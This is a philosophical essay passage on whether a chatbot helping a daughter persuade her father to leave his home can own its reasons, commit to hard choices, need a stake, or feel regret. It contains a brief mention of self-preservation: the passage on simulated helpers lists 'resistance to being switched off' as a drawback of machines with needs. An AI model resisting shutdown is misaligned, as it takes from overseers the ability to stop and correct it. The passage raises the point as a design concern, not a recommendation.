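An agent could own its reasons in a strong or a weak sense. Montemayor says that an intelligent agent ranks her needs by their value, and would not count a ranking that a company had trained into a chatbot as the chatbot's own. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes the related argument that responding to reasons requires intentionality, roughly the capacity to have thoughts about things, and isn't just a pattern of behaviour that engineers could train or code. Semler thinks that an agent can have beliefs and desires without feeling them, and would presumably say that a machine could have intentionality.

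The letter seems to need only the weak sense. The chatbot should be able to explain why it began with the father's refusals, and it should keep to that choice unless someone gives it a better reason for doing otherwise. The daughter's impatience isn't such a reason, but learning that she and her father have already talked it through might be.

Commitment is more demanding, but Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, wants machines to recognise hard choices and leave them to people, rather than commit themselves for us. She thinks a machine may flip a coin when it is uncertain or can't compare the options, but never when they are on a par. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* disagrees, at least about some hard choices. Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026) reports her view that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts values, and that acting on the distortion at scale leads to misalignment,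 in which AI acts against what people value.

The chatbot also needs to work out who should make the choice, because the person at the keyboard is the daughter, not her father. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends Chang's idea from a single person to several people with different interests, although it is about how people develop AI systems, not about families. If staying and moving really are on a par for the father, his commitment is the one that counts. A chatbot that handed the question back to his daughter would have recognised the hard choice but given it to the wrong person. It would do better to help her write a letter that puts the question to him.

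### Whether the chatbot needs something at stake

People who tie caring to needs or vulnerability would say that the chatbot can't really weigh a house against a broken hip, because it can't lose a home or be injured. The father can find his way to the bathroom in the dark in his own house, and somebody who has had to leave a home has some idea how much that matters, while the chatbot has only read about it. Commitment also seems to require a stake, since it is hard to see how something could put its will behind an option if nothing could go well or badly for it.

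The opposite answer is that having something at stake is only how humans came to care about such conflicts. Families sometimes bring in a mediator because she has nothing to gain from the result. The daughter has so much at stake that she probably lies awake worrying that the phone will ring, and this may be why she sees his refusals as a problem of persuasion. She might hear them better if she had less at stake. Defenders of the first answer can reply that the mediator still has a life that can go well or badly, and that she draws on it to understand the family.

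Simulated agents could help to separate these answers. Researchers could build an agent with two needs that conflict, such as warmth and freedom to move about, and train two helpers to look after it. Both helpers would give its needs the same weight, but only one would have needs of its own. The researchers would then test both on a new conflict. If the helper without needs did just as well, designers would have less reason to accept the drawbacks of machines with needs, such as suffering and resistance to being switched off. Someone could still say that this helper didn't care. But while the family friend's wish to write the letter might depend on his having a stake, what he would put in it doesn't seem to.

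### What regret does and what could replace it

Suppose the letter persuades the father to move. A month later, his daughter asks the chatbot to help her write an advertisement for the house. A friend who had helped persuade him would probably ask how he was settling in, and might suggest keeping the bench he built. The father's claim was outweighed, but it would still affect what the friend noticed.

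On one view, an AI couldn't attend properly to a value conflict without regret. If a daughter overrode her father's wishes and felt nothing afterwards, we would doubt that she had ever given them much weight. Regret would then be part of taking a claim seriously, and a chatbot that couldn't feel it could only appear to do so. On another view, regret is valuable because it keeps the overridden claim in mind, prompts people to make amends, and makes them slower to override someone the next time. If something else did all this, regret would be unnecessary.

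Engineers use the word "regret" differently. In decision theory, it usually means the difference between the best result an agent could have had and the one it got. If moving is worth 10 and staying is worth 7, an agent that chooses to move has a regret of 0. Williams was interested in the regret a person can still feel after choosing the better option.

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) develops a formal notion of moral regret for agents with limited resources. Such agents have to trade off breadth (how many beings they consider) against depth (how thoroughly they work out how those beings affect one another). A chatbot might briefly consider the father, the daughter, her children and the neighbours, or it might think hard about how the daughter's fear feeds the father's stubbornness. This kind of regret doesn't require feeling, but it seems to come from the limits of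 the agent's thinking, whereas the daughter could have thought of everything and still feel bad about the keys.

A memory that lasts from one conversation to the next could help the chatbot keep taking the father's loss into account. Bombaerts and colleagues suggest giving models a contextual memory that tracks relationships and features such as vulnerability as they change, along with feedback loops in which a model re-evaluates its earlier decisions. If the chatbot had a record that the father minded losing his workshop, it could mention this when his daughter was choosing furniture for his new room. But storing the record wouldn't be enough, since some AI agents have failed to use helpful information that was available to them. The record would also have to influence what the chatbot brought up unprompted.

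Continued learning, in which a model's training goes on while people use it, would go further by changing how the chatbot treated other families. But it could easily teach the wrong lesson. Suppose the move gains the father 8 in safety and loses him 5 in independence, for a total of +3. A system that learned only from the total would be rewarded for overriding two refusals and become more likely to do it again. The daughter's regret has the opposite effect because it keeps her aware of the loss of 5, even though the choice was right. To imitate this, engineers would have to record the loss separately and train the model to respond by suggesting ways to make up for it and looking harder next time for an option that avoids it.

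Learning from criticism wouldn't be enough either. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes an artificial agent with a duty to wait in front of a bridge and a duty to rescue a drowning person. The agent works out that it can't do both and, having no ranking of the two, chooses at random. If a human judge thinks it chose wrongly, she sends feedback, which the agent uses to improve its ranking for future cases. It can therefore revise its priorities without regretting anything. If it happened to choose rightly, it would receive no correction, and the duty it set aside would have no further effect on it.

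Researchers could test for such a trace with two copies of a chatbot that has a lasting memory. Both would help with the letter, but only one would be told that the father had refused. Later, the daughter would tell both that he had moved and was content, and ask for help with the advertisement. If the copy that knew of the refusal more often asked how he was or suggested keeping something from the house, the overridden claim would still be affecting what it did. The test would not show whether the chatbot minded. The father might reasonably want somebody to mind, though probably his daughter more than the chatbot.
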